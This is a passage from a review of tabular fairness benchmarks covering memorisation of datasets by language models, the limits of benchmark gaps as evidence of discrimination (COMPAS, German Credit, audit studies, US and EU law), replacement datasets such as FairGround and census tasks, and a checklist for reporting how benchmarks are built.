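More states would make the average more precise, but it would still describe one survey in one year, with one set of questions and codes. Kenfack and colleagues address this with 12 tasks from six other sources: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, hospital records, law school records and celebrity photographs. On these tasks, the average demographic parity gap fell from 0.097 to 0.049, with a similar loss of accuracy. This is better evidence that the method works in general than 12 more tasks from the survey would have been, although German Credit adds little. One of its two tasks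 uses sex as the protected attribute and the other uses age, where a test set of 200 borrowers would contain only about 16 younger bad risks.

A simple way to account for the overlap is to average the results within each source before comparing methods. The 132 tasks would then give seven comparisons. The probability of a given method winning all seven by chance is 1 in 128, so seven wins would still be reasonably strong evidence that it is better.

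### Tables that language models have memorised

Some researchers now test language models on these tables by writing out each row as text and asking for a prediction. The table may already be in the model's training data, which includes much of the public web. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) lists Adult and German Credit among the tables at high risk of this, and none of the five papers it reviewed had checked for it.

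In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) gave two older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, part of a table and asked for the next part word for word. Both could continue the opening rows of Adult but showed no evidence of having memorised its other rows. They had memorised some other popular tables more or less completely. Bordt and colleagues did not test German Credit.

They also changed small details in the tables, such as individual digits, and rewrote the column names and categories. These changes should hardly affect the prediction problem, but they reduced accuracy on the memorised tables by an average of 6 percentage points. They made no difference on tables published after the models were trained, so the original scores on the memorised tables were probably partly due to memorisation.

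A model can also retain information about a table that it can't reproduce word for word. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, hid some of the values in a row and asked models to pick the right ones from five options. They found signs of earlier exposure in four of eight public tables. All six models in their summary showed these signs on Adult, and five did on the Taiwanese credit card data. The signs were generally stronger in larger models, so earlier exposure could exaggerate the benefit of using a larger model.

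Their threshold for exposure is low, since a model only has to beat random guessing. A model can infer that someone recorded as a husband is male without any exposure to the Adult dataset. They therefore include stricter comparisons and use McNemar's test to compare each model with a guesser on the same questions. They did not measure by how much exposure raises a model's score on the actual prediction task.

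Memory can make a model look fairer than it is. Suppose that a language model that had never seen German Credit would find 60% of the older bad risks and 40% of the younger ones, a gap of 20 points. If it remembers the correct answer for a random half of the borrowers, it will find 80% and 70%, and the gap will shrink to 10 points. The gap would still be 20 points on a bank's new customers. But if the model remembers the answers for half of the older borrowers and none of the younger ones, it will find 80% and 40%, which doubles the gap. Perfect recall would not eliminate the demographic parity gap, which would equal the difference in base rates, or about 15 points when the age groups are split at 25.

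Memorisation can also distort a comparison between fairness methods. A method that rewrites the rows, for example by removing the age column or describing each borrower in different words, may stop the model from matching them to rows memorised in training. Accuracy would then fall for a reason unrelated to fairness. A researcher can check for this by making a similar change that shouldn't affect fairness, such as renaming the columns, and seeing whether accuracy falls by as much. Researchers can avoid the problem by using a table published after the model was trained, or by training the model only on artificial tables, as Kenfack and colleagues did, which keeps German Credit and every other real table out of the training data.

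## What a benchmark gap can show about discrimination

A benchmark gap measures how a model's outputs differ between two sets of rows. Even if the gap is many times its standard error and memorised answers did not contribute to it, it does not by itself show that anybody discriminated. Under the generic definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination*, a person must suffer a disadvantage because of some trait they have.

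### Five assumptions between a gap and a claim

Someone who moves from "the model's scores differ between groups in this table" to "these people face discrimination" relies on five assumptions.

1. The group column records the trait it is named after.
2. The outcome column is equally accurate for every group.
3. The rows represent the people the claim is about.
4. The model imitates a decision that somebody makes.
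5. The difference arises because someone treats the groups differently, or applies a rule that hurts one group without a good reason.

| Assumption | German Credit, by age | Communities and Crime, by race | COMPAS, by race | Invented groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | Holds | Describes places, not people | Unclear how the county recorded race | Fails |
| Outcome | Probably holds | Only crimes known to police | Only new arrests | Depends on the table |
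| Sample | Only accepted borrowers | Much of three states missing | One Florida county | Depends on the table |
| Decision | Granting a loan, in part | None about a person | Release before trial, in part | Usually none |
| Cause | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The author's assignment rule |

The claim needs all five assumptions, and no column in the data establishes them, but a failed assumption doesn't show that there was no discrimination. With selective labels, where outcomes are recorded only for approved applicants, a bank can be stricter with young applicants and still have records in which older borrowers look worse off.

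A dataset can seem to record a protected attribute without doing so reliably. In German Credit, sex cannot be recovered from the column that seems to contain it. COMPAS does record race, but *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) reports that one of the ProPublica journalists, when asked, did not know how Broward County had classified its defendants. Depending on the police force, recorded race may come from self-identification, state records or an officer's impression. In Wisconsin, a person's recorded race can differ between records in the same jurisdiction.

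The right way to record race also depends on the question, so even an accurate race column can be the wrong one for a particular claim. A landlord who turns a tenant away acts on the race he perceives, so observed race is the better measure for a study of discrimination. For a study of voting, the race people identify with is probably better. Hanna and colleagues cite a comparison of five such measures, each of which produced different results about inequality.

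Fabris and colleagues call Adult's task contrived because predicting whether someone earns more than $50,000 has little use. COMPAS scores do inform a real decision, but they don't settle it. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and other computer scientists and criminal justice researchers point out that most judges may ignore a risk score, and that each jurisdiction decides what to do with a given score. One study they cite found that the predicted chance of rearrest for "high-risk" people ranged from 10% to 42% across tools. Others suggest that judges depart from the scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. A fair score could therefore still lead to unfair detention, but the COMPAS table is poorly suited to detecting this because it does not clearly record who was released before trial.

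Fairness papers also sometimes misidentify which outcome is favorable. One of the *COMPASlicated* team had reviewed several manuscripts that treated a high-risk prediction as the outcome a defendant would want, simply because the data code it as the "positive" class. Other papers count "granted bail" as a good result, although many defendants can't afford bail and stay in jail.

### Arrest is not offending

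The COMPAS label records new arrests, so it misses crimes that lead to no arrest and includes arrests of innocent people. Bao and colleagues also point out that the data follow people for two years, often longer than the case lasted, so some of the arrests came after the pretrial period the score was supposed to cover. They add that the follow-up differs in length between people with and without a new arrest.

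The features have the same problem as the label. A former public defender recalls that police in New Orleans arrested Black men all the time for trivial things, so three past arrests were weak evidence about a Black man there but a sign of serious trouble in a white man. A model that receives only the number of arrests can't account for this difference.

If the error in the label varies by group, a model's measured error rates can be equal across groups even though its true error rates differ. Suppose a court uses a model to score two groups of 1,000 released defendants, and 400 people in each group commit a new crime. Police arrest all 400 in group A but only 200 in group B, where they patrol less. The model has learned from arrests, so it scores the offenders whom police missed like people who committed no new crime.

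| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, arrested | 400, of whom the model flags 240 | 200, of whom it flags 120 |
| Reoffended, not arrested | 0 | 200, of whom it flags 40 |
| Did not reoffend | 600, of whom it flags 120 | 600, of whom it flags 120 |
| Share found, using arrests | 60% | 60% |
| False alarms, using arrests | 20% (120 of 600) | 20% (160 of 800) |
| Share found, using offences | 60% | 40% (160 of 400) |
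| False alarms, using offences | 20% | 20% |

The model satisfies equalized odds exactly when measured against the arrest label, but it flags 60% of the people who actually reoffend in the heavily policed group and 40% in the other group. A fairness correction wouldn't change this 20-point gap, because the table doesn't contain the information needed to detect it. More data of the same kind wouldn't help.

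Researchers can at least work out how much a hidden error could matter. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, did this for COMPAS. Using arrests, the tool wrongly flagged 23% of the white defendants who stayed out of trouble and missed 48% of those who did not. They asked what these rates would be if white defendants had really reoffended as often as police rearrested Black ones. That would require another 12% of all white defendants to have reoffended without an arrest. (They assume for simplicity that arrests capture all reoffending by Black defendants.)

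The answer depends on which reoffenders escaped arrest. The table shows the method applied to 1,000 white defendants with a rearrest rate of 40%, close to the real one. This gives 400 recorded reoffenders and 120 hidden ones.

| How COMPAS scored the 120 hidden reoffenders | False alarms | Missed reoffenders |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden reoffenders (the recorded figures) | 23% | 48% |
| All low risk | 29% | 60% |
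| Like people without a new arrest | 23% | 55% |
| Like people with a new arrest | 16% | 48% |
| All high risk | 4% | 37% |

For Black defendants, ProPublica found a false alarm rate of about 45% and a miss rate of about 28%. White defendants therefore have fewer false alarms and more misses in every row, but the gap in false alarms could be anywhere from 16 to 41 percentage points. Fogliato and colleagues found that most of the possibilities made the disparities larger than the recorded ones. This calculation weakens a common defence of COMPAS, that its unequal error rates are a side effect of unequal rearrest rates, because the error rates still differ when the two groups reoffend equally often.

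Whether police arrest Black offenders more readily than white offenders seems to depend on the crime. There is good reason to think they do for drug crimes. Surveys cited by Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* suggest that white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, while Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. The paper also examined about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one offender and one victim. Within a state, arrest rates for murder and rape were similar for Black and white offenders, while arrest rates for robbery and assault were generally higher for white offenders.

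Much of that difference came from lower arrest rates in places where more of the offenders were Black. Police may put less effort into crimes against Black victims there, or residents who distrust the police may cooperate less. These records also leave out unreported crimes. So a researcher who wants to correct the label can't assume even the direction of the error, which may vary by crime type and place.

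A second measurement of the outcome sometimes exposes such an error. *Measurement and Fairness* describes a tool that US health systems used to pick patients for extra care. It predicted each patient's future costs as a stand-in for medical need, and only 18% of the patients it picked were Black. Researchers who also had data on the patients' health found that Black and white patients with similar needs had very different costs, partly because of different access to care. COMPAS has no such second measurement. Comparing it with another score built on arrests would be falsely reassuring, because both would share the same error. Some criminologists ask people directly about their offending, which helps, but the public table doesn't include such answers.

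### What makes an attribute a protected one

Invented groups raise a more basic question than whether a column is accurate, which is whether the groups have anything a fairness method could protect. For example, an author might split thyroid patients at random and call the halves ethnic groups.

Social scientists usually understand race as a social position rather than a physical trait. Hanna and colleagues trace today's racial categories to slavery, colonial rule and the censuses of states that wanted to count and rank people. The categories could have been different, but they have real effects on where people live, what they earn and how others treat them. On this view, "Black" in a US dataset refers to a social position that this history produced.

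*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) makes a similar argument about sex, which fairness research usually treats as a physical feature like shoe size. An employer who refused to hire people with size 8 feet would mainly seem irrational. Refusing to hire women is a different kind of wrong because of what being a woman has meant for people's work, pay and standing. If those meanings are what make the refusal discrimination, a data column without them leaves out what makes sex relevant to discrimination.

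Many philosophers build this into the definition. Lippert-Rasmussen reserves "group discrimination" for treatment based on membership of a socially salient group, meaning one that affects how people deal with each other in many parts of life. Racial and religious groups qualify, unlike people who share a star sign. He lists three main accounts of why such discrimination is wrong: it causes harm, it shows disrespect, or it creates unequal social relations. None fits the invented thyroid groups well. Members of "group 1" don't face the same disadvantage again from landlords and employers, so the harm doesn't accumulate. Nobody has heard of these groups, so nobody can look down on them, and they have no place in a social hierarchy.

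Other philosophers accept any trait as a basis for discrimination, including having been born in a pink hospital, but even on their view a gap between randomly assigned groups doesn't show that the doctors discriminated. Holroyd sets out Lippert-Rasmussen's conditions for direct discrimination, one of which is that the discriminator treats someone worse because that person has, or seems to have, a certain property. A benchmark's creator invents the groups after the doctors have made their diagnoses, so no doctor could have acted on a patient's group. If a hospital later used the invented column to ration care, its patients could fairly complain of arbitrary treatment, but not of ethnic discrimination.

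Those who take a statistical view reply that none of this matters to a method. Measuring or narrowing a demographic parity gap only requires dividing the rows into groups, and any division would work, such as people with and without size 8 feet. This is correct about methods, but the disagreement is mostly about which conclusions a paper may draw.

| Claim | What it requires of the groups |
|---|---|
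| The method narrowed the gap on these rows | Any partition |
| The method always narrows the gap under stated conditions | Any partition that meets the conditions |
| The method would do as well for real ethnic groups | A partition that resembles them in size, base rates, overlap and label error |
| The method would reduce ethnic discrimination | Real ethnic groups, and a decision that affects them |

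The third row's claim about real ethnic groups is the one papers most often make without support. A partition can closely resemble those groups, but someone has to compare the two to show that it does.

The names of the groups can also mislead readers. Hanna and colleagues discuss a proposal to replace racial categories with "race-like" ones that a program would find in data on segregation. They object partly because readers would still interpret the new categories as race. The same is likely to happen when a paper describes arbitrary groups of patients as ethnic, so "group 1" and "group 2" would be better labels.

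Their criticism also applies to benchmarks with real groups. Most fairness measures treat groups as interchangeable. A lender that approves 60% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants has a gap of 10 percentage points, and so does a lender with the figures reversed. Whether this is a defect depends on what discrimination is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the social salience view, on which an advantaged group can also suffer discrimination, with a view that limits the term to disadvantaged groups. A gap without a direction fits the first view but is hard to reconcile with the second. Reporting which group did worse takes no extra work and lets readers who hold either view use the result.

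### Evidence from real decisions

Stronger evidence of discrimination comes from studies that examine a decision and control, or at least record, what the decision-maker knew. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan ran an experiment of this kind, published in 2004 as *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* They answered about 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with made-up résumés. They randomly gave each résumé a name more common among white Americans or one more common among Black Americans.

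| | White-sounding name | Black-sounding name |
|---|---|---|
| Résumés sent | 2,435 | 2,435 |
| Employers' callbacks | 235 (9.7%) | 157 (6.4%) |

The 3.2-point gap is about four times its standard error, assuming the résumés are independent. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks.

This experiment resembles the invented groups in outlier benchmarks in that the researchers made up the people and assigned their groups at random. But they assigned the groups before the decision, and the employers saw the names and knew what they suggested. Because of the random assignment, the two sets of résumés differed only by chance in everything except the names, so the names caused the gap. The callback is also the employer's decision itself, not a doubtful label used in its place. Adding random groups to a finished benchmark table can't reveal anything about how people behaved.

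The experiment measured callbacks, not job offers, for certain kinds of job in two cities, and a name may suggest social class as well as race. Kohler-Hausmann has argued, in work that Hanna and colleagues cite, that such studies can't isolate the effect of race, though some can still support a judgement that the treatment was wrong. It may make little difference to the applicant whether an employer objected to race alone or to everything the employer associated with the name.

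For lending, the classic study is *Mortgage Lending in Boston* (1996), by Alicia Munnell and colleagues at the city's Federal Reserve Bank. They collected about 3,000 mortgage applications from 1990, including those that lenders refused. Lenders had turned down 28% of Black and Hispanic applicants and 10% of white ones. After the researchers adjusted for dozens of other details, such as debts and credit history, this 18-point gap shrank to about 8 points. More than half of it was therefore associated with differences that the lenders could see on paper.

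German Credit can't support this analysis because it includes no refused applications. The Boston result is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, and critics disputed both its data and its adjustments. Loan officers may have known something relevant that the researchers didn't. The adjustment could also hide discrimination if some applicants had poor credit histories because earlier lenders had treated them badly.

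The size of a gap can depend heavily on what researchers adjust for. In the 1970s, Berkeley's graduate school admitted 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann recount that the gap vanished when researchers compared applicants to the same department, because women applied more often to departments with few places relative to the number of applicants. Just two departments could produce exactly these overall rates if one admitted 50% of applicants and the other 20%, regardless of sex, and 80% of men but only 50% of women applied to the first.

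The usual conclusion is that the departments did not discriminate. In the causal diagrams that some fairness researchers use, sex affects admission both directly and through the choice of department, and only the direct effect counts as intentional discrimination. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the diagram assumes an applicant's sex could change while everything else stayed the same. They argue that many of the supposed effects of sex are part of what it means to be a woman in that society, so the direct path doesn't isolate a real effect.

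Despite their objection, the 9-point gap is still poor evidence that admissions committees preferred men if women did as well as men in each department. But the admissions figures can't show whether the university had good reasons to offer so few places in the subjects women chose, which is a question about a rule rather than about the treatment of individual applicants.

### Unequal treatment and unequal effect in law

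The law similarly distinguishes unequal treatment from unequal effect. Unequal treatment, which US lawyers call disparate treatment and European lawyers call direct discrimination, means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute. Unequal effect, called disparate impact in the US and indirect discrimination in Europe, arises when a neutral-looking rule puts one group at a disadvantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who hires only people with a high school diploma in a place where fewer Black people than white people have one.

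EU directives prohibit both kinds, but they allow a rule with an unequal effect if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The rules on race and sex extend to goods and services, while the rules on age apply only to work. The age gap in German Credit would therefore not by itself fall under EU equality law, though national laws can go further.

In 2026, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulations under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, decided to stop using disparate impact under that law, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The CFPB's rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), takes effect on 21 July 2026 and presents the change as a clarification of what the statute requires. Opponents see it as a major loss, and the National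 Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* lists it among three cuts to the old regulation.

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association sued over the rule on 29 October 2026, with the National Consumer Law Center among their lawyers (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

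Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, a guide to the new rule, advises US lenders to keep testing for unequal effects, because they can still be liable for them under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and under many state laws. New Jersey also has a new rule on unequal effects. Mortgage lenders are challenging it in court, saying it pushes them towards race-conscious decisions that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

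Some fairness corrections, including ThresholdOptimizer, give each group its own threshold. If a bank applied this to race, two applicants with the same score could get different decisions because of their race. That looks like unequal treatment, even though the aim is to reduce an unequal effect. The correction would still count as a success on a benchmark that measures only the size of the gap.

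A demographic parity gap measures an effect, so it can at most begin a legal argument. A court would also want to know whether the lender had a good reason for its rule, which the tables don't record, and often whether another rule would have worked as well with less harm. A gap is even weaker evidence of unequal treatment, because it can arise when nobody has looked at the protected attribute, and any accurate model can produce one when groups have different base rates.

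### Should researchers retire the old tables?

Bao and colleagues want researchers to stop using COMPAS and similar data as generic examples for new fairness methods. One reason they give is that the labels are too unreliable to show which method is fairer. They also worry that people outside computer science may take a better score on COMPAS as a finding about criminal justice. Researchers who only wanted to test an algorithm can then end up supplying arguments in a debate about bail and prisons.

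They blame the continued use of these datasets on publishing practices in computer science, and suggest that reviewers should encourage well-designed simulations instead. Reviewers expect the usual benchmarks and may reject a paper that leaves one out. Authors sometimes have less than a week to add an experiment during review, which encourages them to use any free dataset with people and demographic labels.

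Fabris and colleagues also identify faults that have little to do with the labels. The racial categories in Adult and COMPAS are out of date, and Adult caps the largest capital gains to protect people's identities. COMPAS, by contrast, lists defendants' criminal records next to obvious identifiers, which makes it trivial to find out who they are. Every copy of the dataset continues that harm, whatever the scientific value of the experiment.

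The case for keeping the tables is that they are public, many earlier results use them, and their users could not have made up the data to suit an algorithm. These advantages are real but smaller than they look. Results on COMPAS may not be comparable because papers handle its race column so differently. Researchers using a familiar table can also still choose the cut, the groups or the sample that makes their method look best. Simulations make this even easier, so they are an improvement only if they meet the conditions for a valid injection test.

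On balance, the critics are right that another win for a new method on COMPAS or German Credit adds little. The old datasets remain useful for reproducing an earlier result or checking that new software gives the same answer as old software, because neither task depends on what the columns mean. COMPAS also remains a source on its original subject, since researchers studying how the scores worked in Broward County in 2013 and 2014 need that county's records. They would have to deal with arrests, judges and missing cases as part of the research.

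## Choosing a data source and reporting how the benchmark was built

The right replacement for the old datasets depends on the claim being tested. A simulation with an unbiased control is the best source for showing that a method corrects one kind of bias. A claim about one industry requires data from that industry, such as the Bank Account Fraud suite for fraud detection. A claim that a method works in varied conditions requires many real datasets with no people in common.

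Supporting a claim about discrimination requires records of real decisions, which few general-purpose tabular datasets contain. The main replacements for the old benchmarks are therefore mostly suited to claims about methods.

| Source | What it records | Groups | Outcome | Main remaining faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census tasks | Survey answers, with up to 3.2 million people per task | Age, race, sex | Five yes-or-no questions, such as whether a commute takes over 20 minutes | US only; contrived outcomes |
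| FairGround | 44 tables on lending, law, health, education and other subjects | 136 combinations of a table with one or more protected attributes | Differs by table | Nearly 60% US data; many tables share a source |
| Student Performance | 649 students at two Portuguese schools | Sex, age | Final grade, cut at about 10 | Small; little gap by sex; age partly reflects past failures |

### Five tasks from a US census survey

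Ding and colleagues released the census tasks in the paper that traced the source of Adult. The data come from the American Community Survey, which goes to about 3.5 million households a year. The law requires people to answer, so the sample is more representative than most. Researchers can build each task for any state or Puerto Rico and for any year from 2014 to 2018. The table gives the nationwide versions for 2018.

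| Task | People included | Rows | Accuracy of one guess for everyone | Accuracy of the better of two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns over $50,000 | Over 16, working, earning at least $100 | 1,664,500 | 63.1% | 79.7% |
| Has public health insurance | Under 65, income below $30,000 | 1,138,289 | 70.2% | 78.5% |
| Had the same address a year ago | Aged 18 to 35 | 620,937 | 73.6% | 75.7% |
| Has a job | Aged 16 to 90 | 3,236,107 | 56.7% | 78.5% |
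| Commutes for over 20 minutes | Over 16, employed | 1,466,648 | 56.3% | 65.0% |

These outcomes are still contrived. Ding and colleagues chose 20 minutes because it was the median commute, and $50,000 so that the task could replace Adult, although their own experiment had shown how much that threshold matters. They also offer other income cutoffs. About 37% of the people in the new income task earn more than $50,000, compared with 24% in Adult, so the same threshold now splits the data more evenly. No lender or employer needs to predict whether someone moved house last year, and it is hard to say which answer would be favourable.

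Another weakness of the address task is that logistic regression, the simpler of the two models, was right 73.7% of the time, barely better than the 73.6% from guessing that everyone had stayed put. Such a model may give nearly everyone the same prediction, and its demographic parity gap would then be close to zero whatever the method.

The tasks are most useful for testing whether a result holds in more than one place. On the income task, a method that rewrites the data before training cut the demographic parity gap by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. Giving each group its own threshold lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. A model that satisfied demographic parity in one state could violate it in another. The gap varied much less over time than between states, staying almost constant through 2018 for a model trained on 2014 data.

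Ding and colleagues also compared one national model with separate models for each state. After correction with group thresholds, accuracy was 79.2% for the national model and 80.2% for the state models. They count this in favour of correcting state by state. But accuracy without any correction rose by about as much, from 81.7% to 82.8%. The correction therefore lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points in both cases, and the gain came from modelling the states separately.

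### FairGround's 136 scenarios

FairGround is a collection of tables with software that downloads and prepares them. In *Bias Begins with Data*, Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025) call each combination of a table and its protected attributes a scenario. They annotated every table by hand with 35 kinds of information, including where the data came from and which outcome is good for the person concerned. The software calculates 27 more, such as each group's base rate.

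FairGround reports that a dataset's name often doesn't identify it. "Bank Marketing", for example, refers to four files with between 4,119 and 45,211 rows. FairGround lists each file as a separate table, which prevents confusion but inflates the dataset count. Its 44 tables come from about 22 sources, three of which are artificial. Ten of the tables are versions of the census tasks, and four are versions of German Credit.

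Simson and colleagues ran seven fairness corrections and an uncorrected logistic regression on every scenario, with five random splits each, for a total of 5,440 models. No correction was consistently the best, and many changed the results by no more than 0.01. (What they call the equalized odds difference compares only true positive rates, so it is the equal opportunity gap.)

They then looked for properties of the data that predicted how well each correction would work. For every correction, it mattered how accurately a program could guess the protected attribute from the other columns. Differences in base rates mattered for some corrections and hardly at all for others. These findings give researchers a better reason to choose a table than its popularity. Researchers testing a method meant to hide people's sex from a model, for example, should include some tables where the other columns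 reveal sex and some where they don't.

Few researchers can run every experiment on 136 scenarios, so FairGround includes an algorithm that picks a small, varied collection. The algorithm treats two scenarios as similar if the corrections had similar effects on both, as measured by rank correlation.

1. Start with the scenario that has the lowest average correlation with all the others.
2. Add the scenario with the lowest average correlation with those already chosen, and remove the other scenarios from the same table.
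3. Repeat until there are five scenarios, or until no remaining scenario has an average correlation below zero.

The second stopping rule produced 22 scenarios from only 12 sources, because the algorithm treats different versions of a dataset as different tables. The same 1,000 German loans appear three times. Two more scenarios come from Communities and Crime, one grouping places by their share of Asian residents and the other by their share of residents aged 12 to 21.

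The algorithm may also choose a table partly because it is small. Results from small tables vary more by chance, which tends to weaken their correlation with results from other tables. The algorithm's second choice was a heart disease table with 303 patients. Repeating the selection on results from new random splits would show how much it depends on chance.

The FairGround collections seem to give more corrections a chance to do well. On Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, three of the seven corrections never came first on either fairness measure. But three tables leave few chances to come first, so it is fairer to compare sets of equal size. On the five tables that Friedler and colleagues used, two corrections never came first, while on a five-table FairGround collection every correction came first at least once. However, the algorithm had picked that collection using the same corrections,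 so the comparison needs repeating with new corrections.

### The search for a European table

Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, wanted an open tabular dataset about Europeans, no more than 25 years old, with an outcome that was clearly good or bad for the person. They searched a catalogue of more than 200 fairness datasets. Filtering by type of data and task left 22. Three of these were European, and only two of those three contained data from this century. One was the Dutch census of 2001, which requires approval to use, so only Student Performance remained.

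One study tested the same correction on three datasets, gradually tightening its demographic parity constraint. It left out German Credit because that dataset's sex column is unusable.

| Data and groups | Result as the constraint became stricter |
|---|---|
| Adult, by sex | Small initial gaps narrowed; accuracy fell at the first step and then barely changed |
| COMPAS, by sex | Gaps widened at first, then narrowed as accuracy fell sharply |
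| Student Performance, by sex | Almost no demographic parity or equal opportunity gap to begin with, and no improvement |
| Student Performance, by age | A clear demographic parity gap narrowed even under a weak constraint |

A paper that used only Adult could recommend this correction at almost any setting, while one that used only COMPAS might advise against it at most settings.

Student Performance is a weak replacement. It has little bias by sex to correct, and Legast and colleagues question whether age should count as a protected attribute. Students aged 18 or over are usually in the dataset because they failed an earlier year, and past failure is a reasonable predictor of future grades. Legast and colleagues advise researchers to look beyond open data if necessary. For a claim about a European bank or school system, that probably means negotiating access to its records.

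### What libraries do with a flawed table

People often discover faults in a dataset only after years of use, and the maintainers of software libraries that include it then have to decide what to do with it. Boston Housing is a well-documented case. David Harrison and Daniel Rubinfeld compiled it in the 1970s to estimate how much households would pay for cleaner air. Its 506 rows describe areas around Boston, and machine learning researchers later used it to test programs that predict house prices.

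One of its columns, called B, is a transformed version of the Black share of a town's population. If b is that share, then

B = 1000(b − 0.63)²

Harrison and Rubinfeld assumed that house prices fall as b rises from a low level but are higher again where b is very high. *Revisiting the Boston Housing Dataset*, from the open-source fairness library Fairlearn, objects that they gave no evidence for this curve or for a turning point of 63%. The formula also loses information. A town that is 43% Black and one that is 83% Black both have a B of 40, so a researcher cannot tell from B which has a Black majority. Every share above 26%, except 63% itself, gives the same B as one other share.

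In October 2020 the maintainers of scikit-learn, a popular machine learning library, discussed whether to phase the table out, hide it, or keep it and explain the problem. In *About the Boston housing prices dataset*, Nunez-Iglesias (2020) leaned towards keeping it for education but wanted a warning whenever someone loaded it. He also described how an image-processing library had replaced a controversial test photograph. For two versions, the old command gave a warning and returned a different picture, and then the developers removed the original.

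According to scikit-learn's *sklearn.datasets.load_boston*, the maintainers deprecated the function for loading the Boston housing table in version 1.0 and scheduled the function's removal for version 1.2. In their notice, they recommend two other housing tables and give code for fetching the original to study its ethical problems. Fairlearn kept the table as a teaching example. Its loading function gives a warning by default, which users can turn off with "warn=False".

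The example code in both libraries' documentation switches off warnings before loading the table, so anyone who copies it won't see the warning.

Withdrawing a dataset also doesn't always stop people from using it. *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) describes a study of three image collections that were used hundreds of times in published papers months after being withdrawn by their creators. Poor communication is part of the reason. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) reports that three of six prominent withdrawals were not explained. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) points out that withdrawn data can also remain in other datasets.

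### Did the corrected German Credit file replace the old one?

Some researchers, though not all, have switched to the corrected release. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts need from explanations of automated decisions, uses it. The study also reports that 5% of loans were bad before oversampling, the rate used in the earlier example of how oversampling changes the age gap.

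Other papers still use the old codes. *EARN Fairness* (2024), which asks people affected by a system to help choose its fairness measures, treats people marked "yes" in the foreign-worker column as the protected group. Under the 1994 codes, that group is the German majority. Gupta and colleagues (2026) take gender from the old marital-status column. They describe how they grouped single and divorced people, but not what they did with the code labelled as married or widowed men, which actually marks single women.

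The correction is easy to miss. The UCI Machine Learning Repository page for the corrected release describes severe errors in the old one, but the old release's page still lists the faulty codes without a warning. Someone who searches for the familiar name will find the old release. Even FairGround includes three versions of it alongside the corrected one.

These cases suggest that the file the software loads by default matters most, though they are not a controlled comparison. The familiar name should load the corrected file. The old file should remain available under an explicit version number, with a warning, for people who need to reproduce earlier results. For German Credit, the software would also have to stop offering sex as a protected attribute. Removing data makes more sense when its existence does harm, as with records that identify people.

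*Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) argues that benchmarks are easier to retire than training data, because researchers can run the replacement on existing models straight away. This is less true of fairness tables, since researchers have to train most methods on each new table before testing them.

### A reporting checklist

Whatever the source, other researchers need to know how the author turned it into a benchmark. Each item below guards against a particular error.

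| Item | What to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Source version | The exact file, its release and where it came from | Comparing results from different data |
| Unit | What one row represents | The ecological fallacy |
| Origin of the groups | Whether they are recorded, inferred or invented, and from which column | Presenting miscoded or invented groups as real ones |
| Cutoffs | Each cut in original units, the share of rows above it and the reason for it | Picking the cut with the largest gap, or confusing a percentile with a value |
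| Sampling | The rule, the code and the random seed | Blaming a method for a trade-off that the sampling created |
| Base rates | The number of people and of positive outcomes in each group | Blaming a model for a difference already in the data |
| Dropped data | Which rows and columns the author removed, and why | Losing a small group or an important feature without noticing |
| Uncertainty | An interval for each gap and for each difference between methods | Mistaking chance for an improvement |
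| Claim | Whether the result concerns a method or a real institution | Presenting a successful method as evidence about discrimination |

Small omissions in reporting how a benchmark was built can matter. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* counts a final grade of 10 in Student Performance as a failure, while *A Suite of Fairness Datasets for Tabular Classification* counts it as a pass. Narla ran two tests on one law school table, one with race among the model's inputs and one without. With the same type of model and the same correction, the remaining demographic parity gap was 3.0 points with race and 1.4 without it.

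*A Suite of Fairness Datasets for Tabular Classification* provides a published benchmark for trying out the checklist. It includes a version of Communities and Crime called "us_crime".

| Item | What the paper gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Source version | OpenML, a public data archive; 1,994 rows | The release, and whether the values are scaled |
| Unit | Nothing | That each row is a community |
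| Origin of the groups | The name "blackgt6pct" | The original column, and what 6% refers to |
| Cutoffs | The name "crimegt70pct" | The cut in original units, and any reason for it |
| Sampling | Five-fold cross-validation | The random seed |
| Base rates | The ratio between the groups, in a chart | The figures for each group |
| Dropped data | 102 remaining columns, none with missing values | The names of the dropped columns |
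| Uncertainty | Standard deviations over the five folds | Intervals for the gaps |
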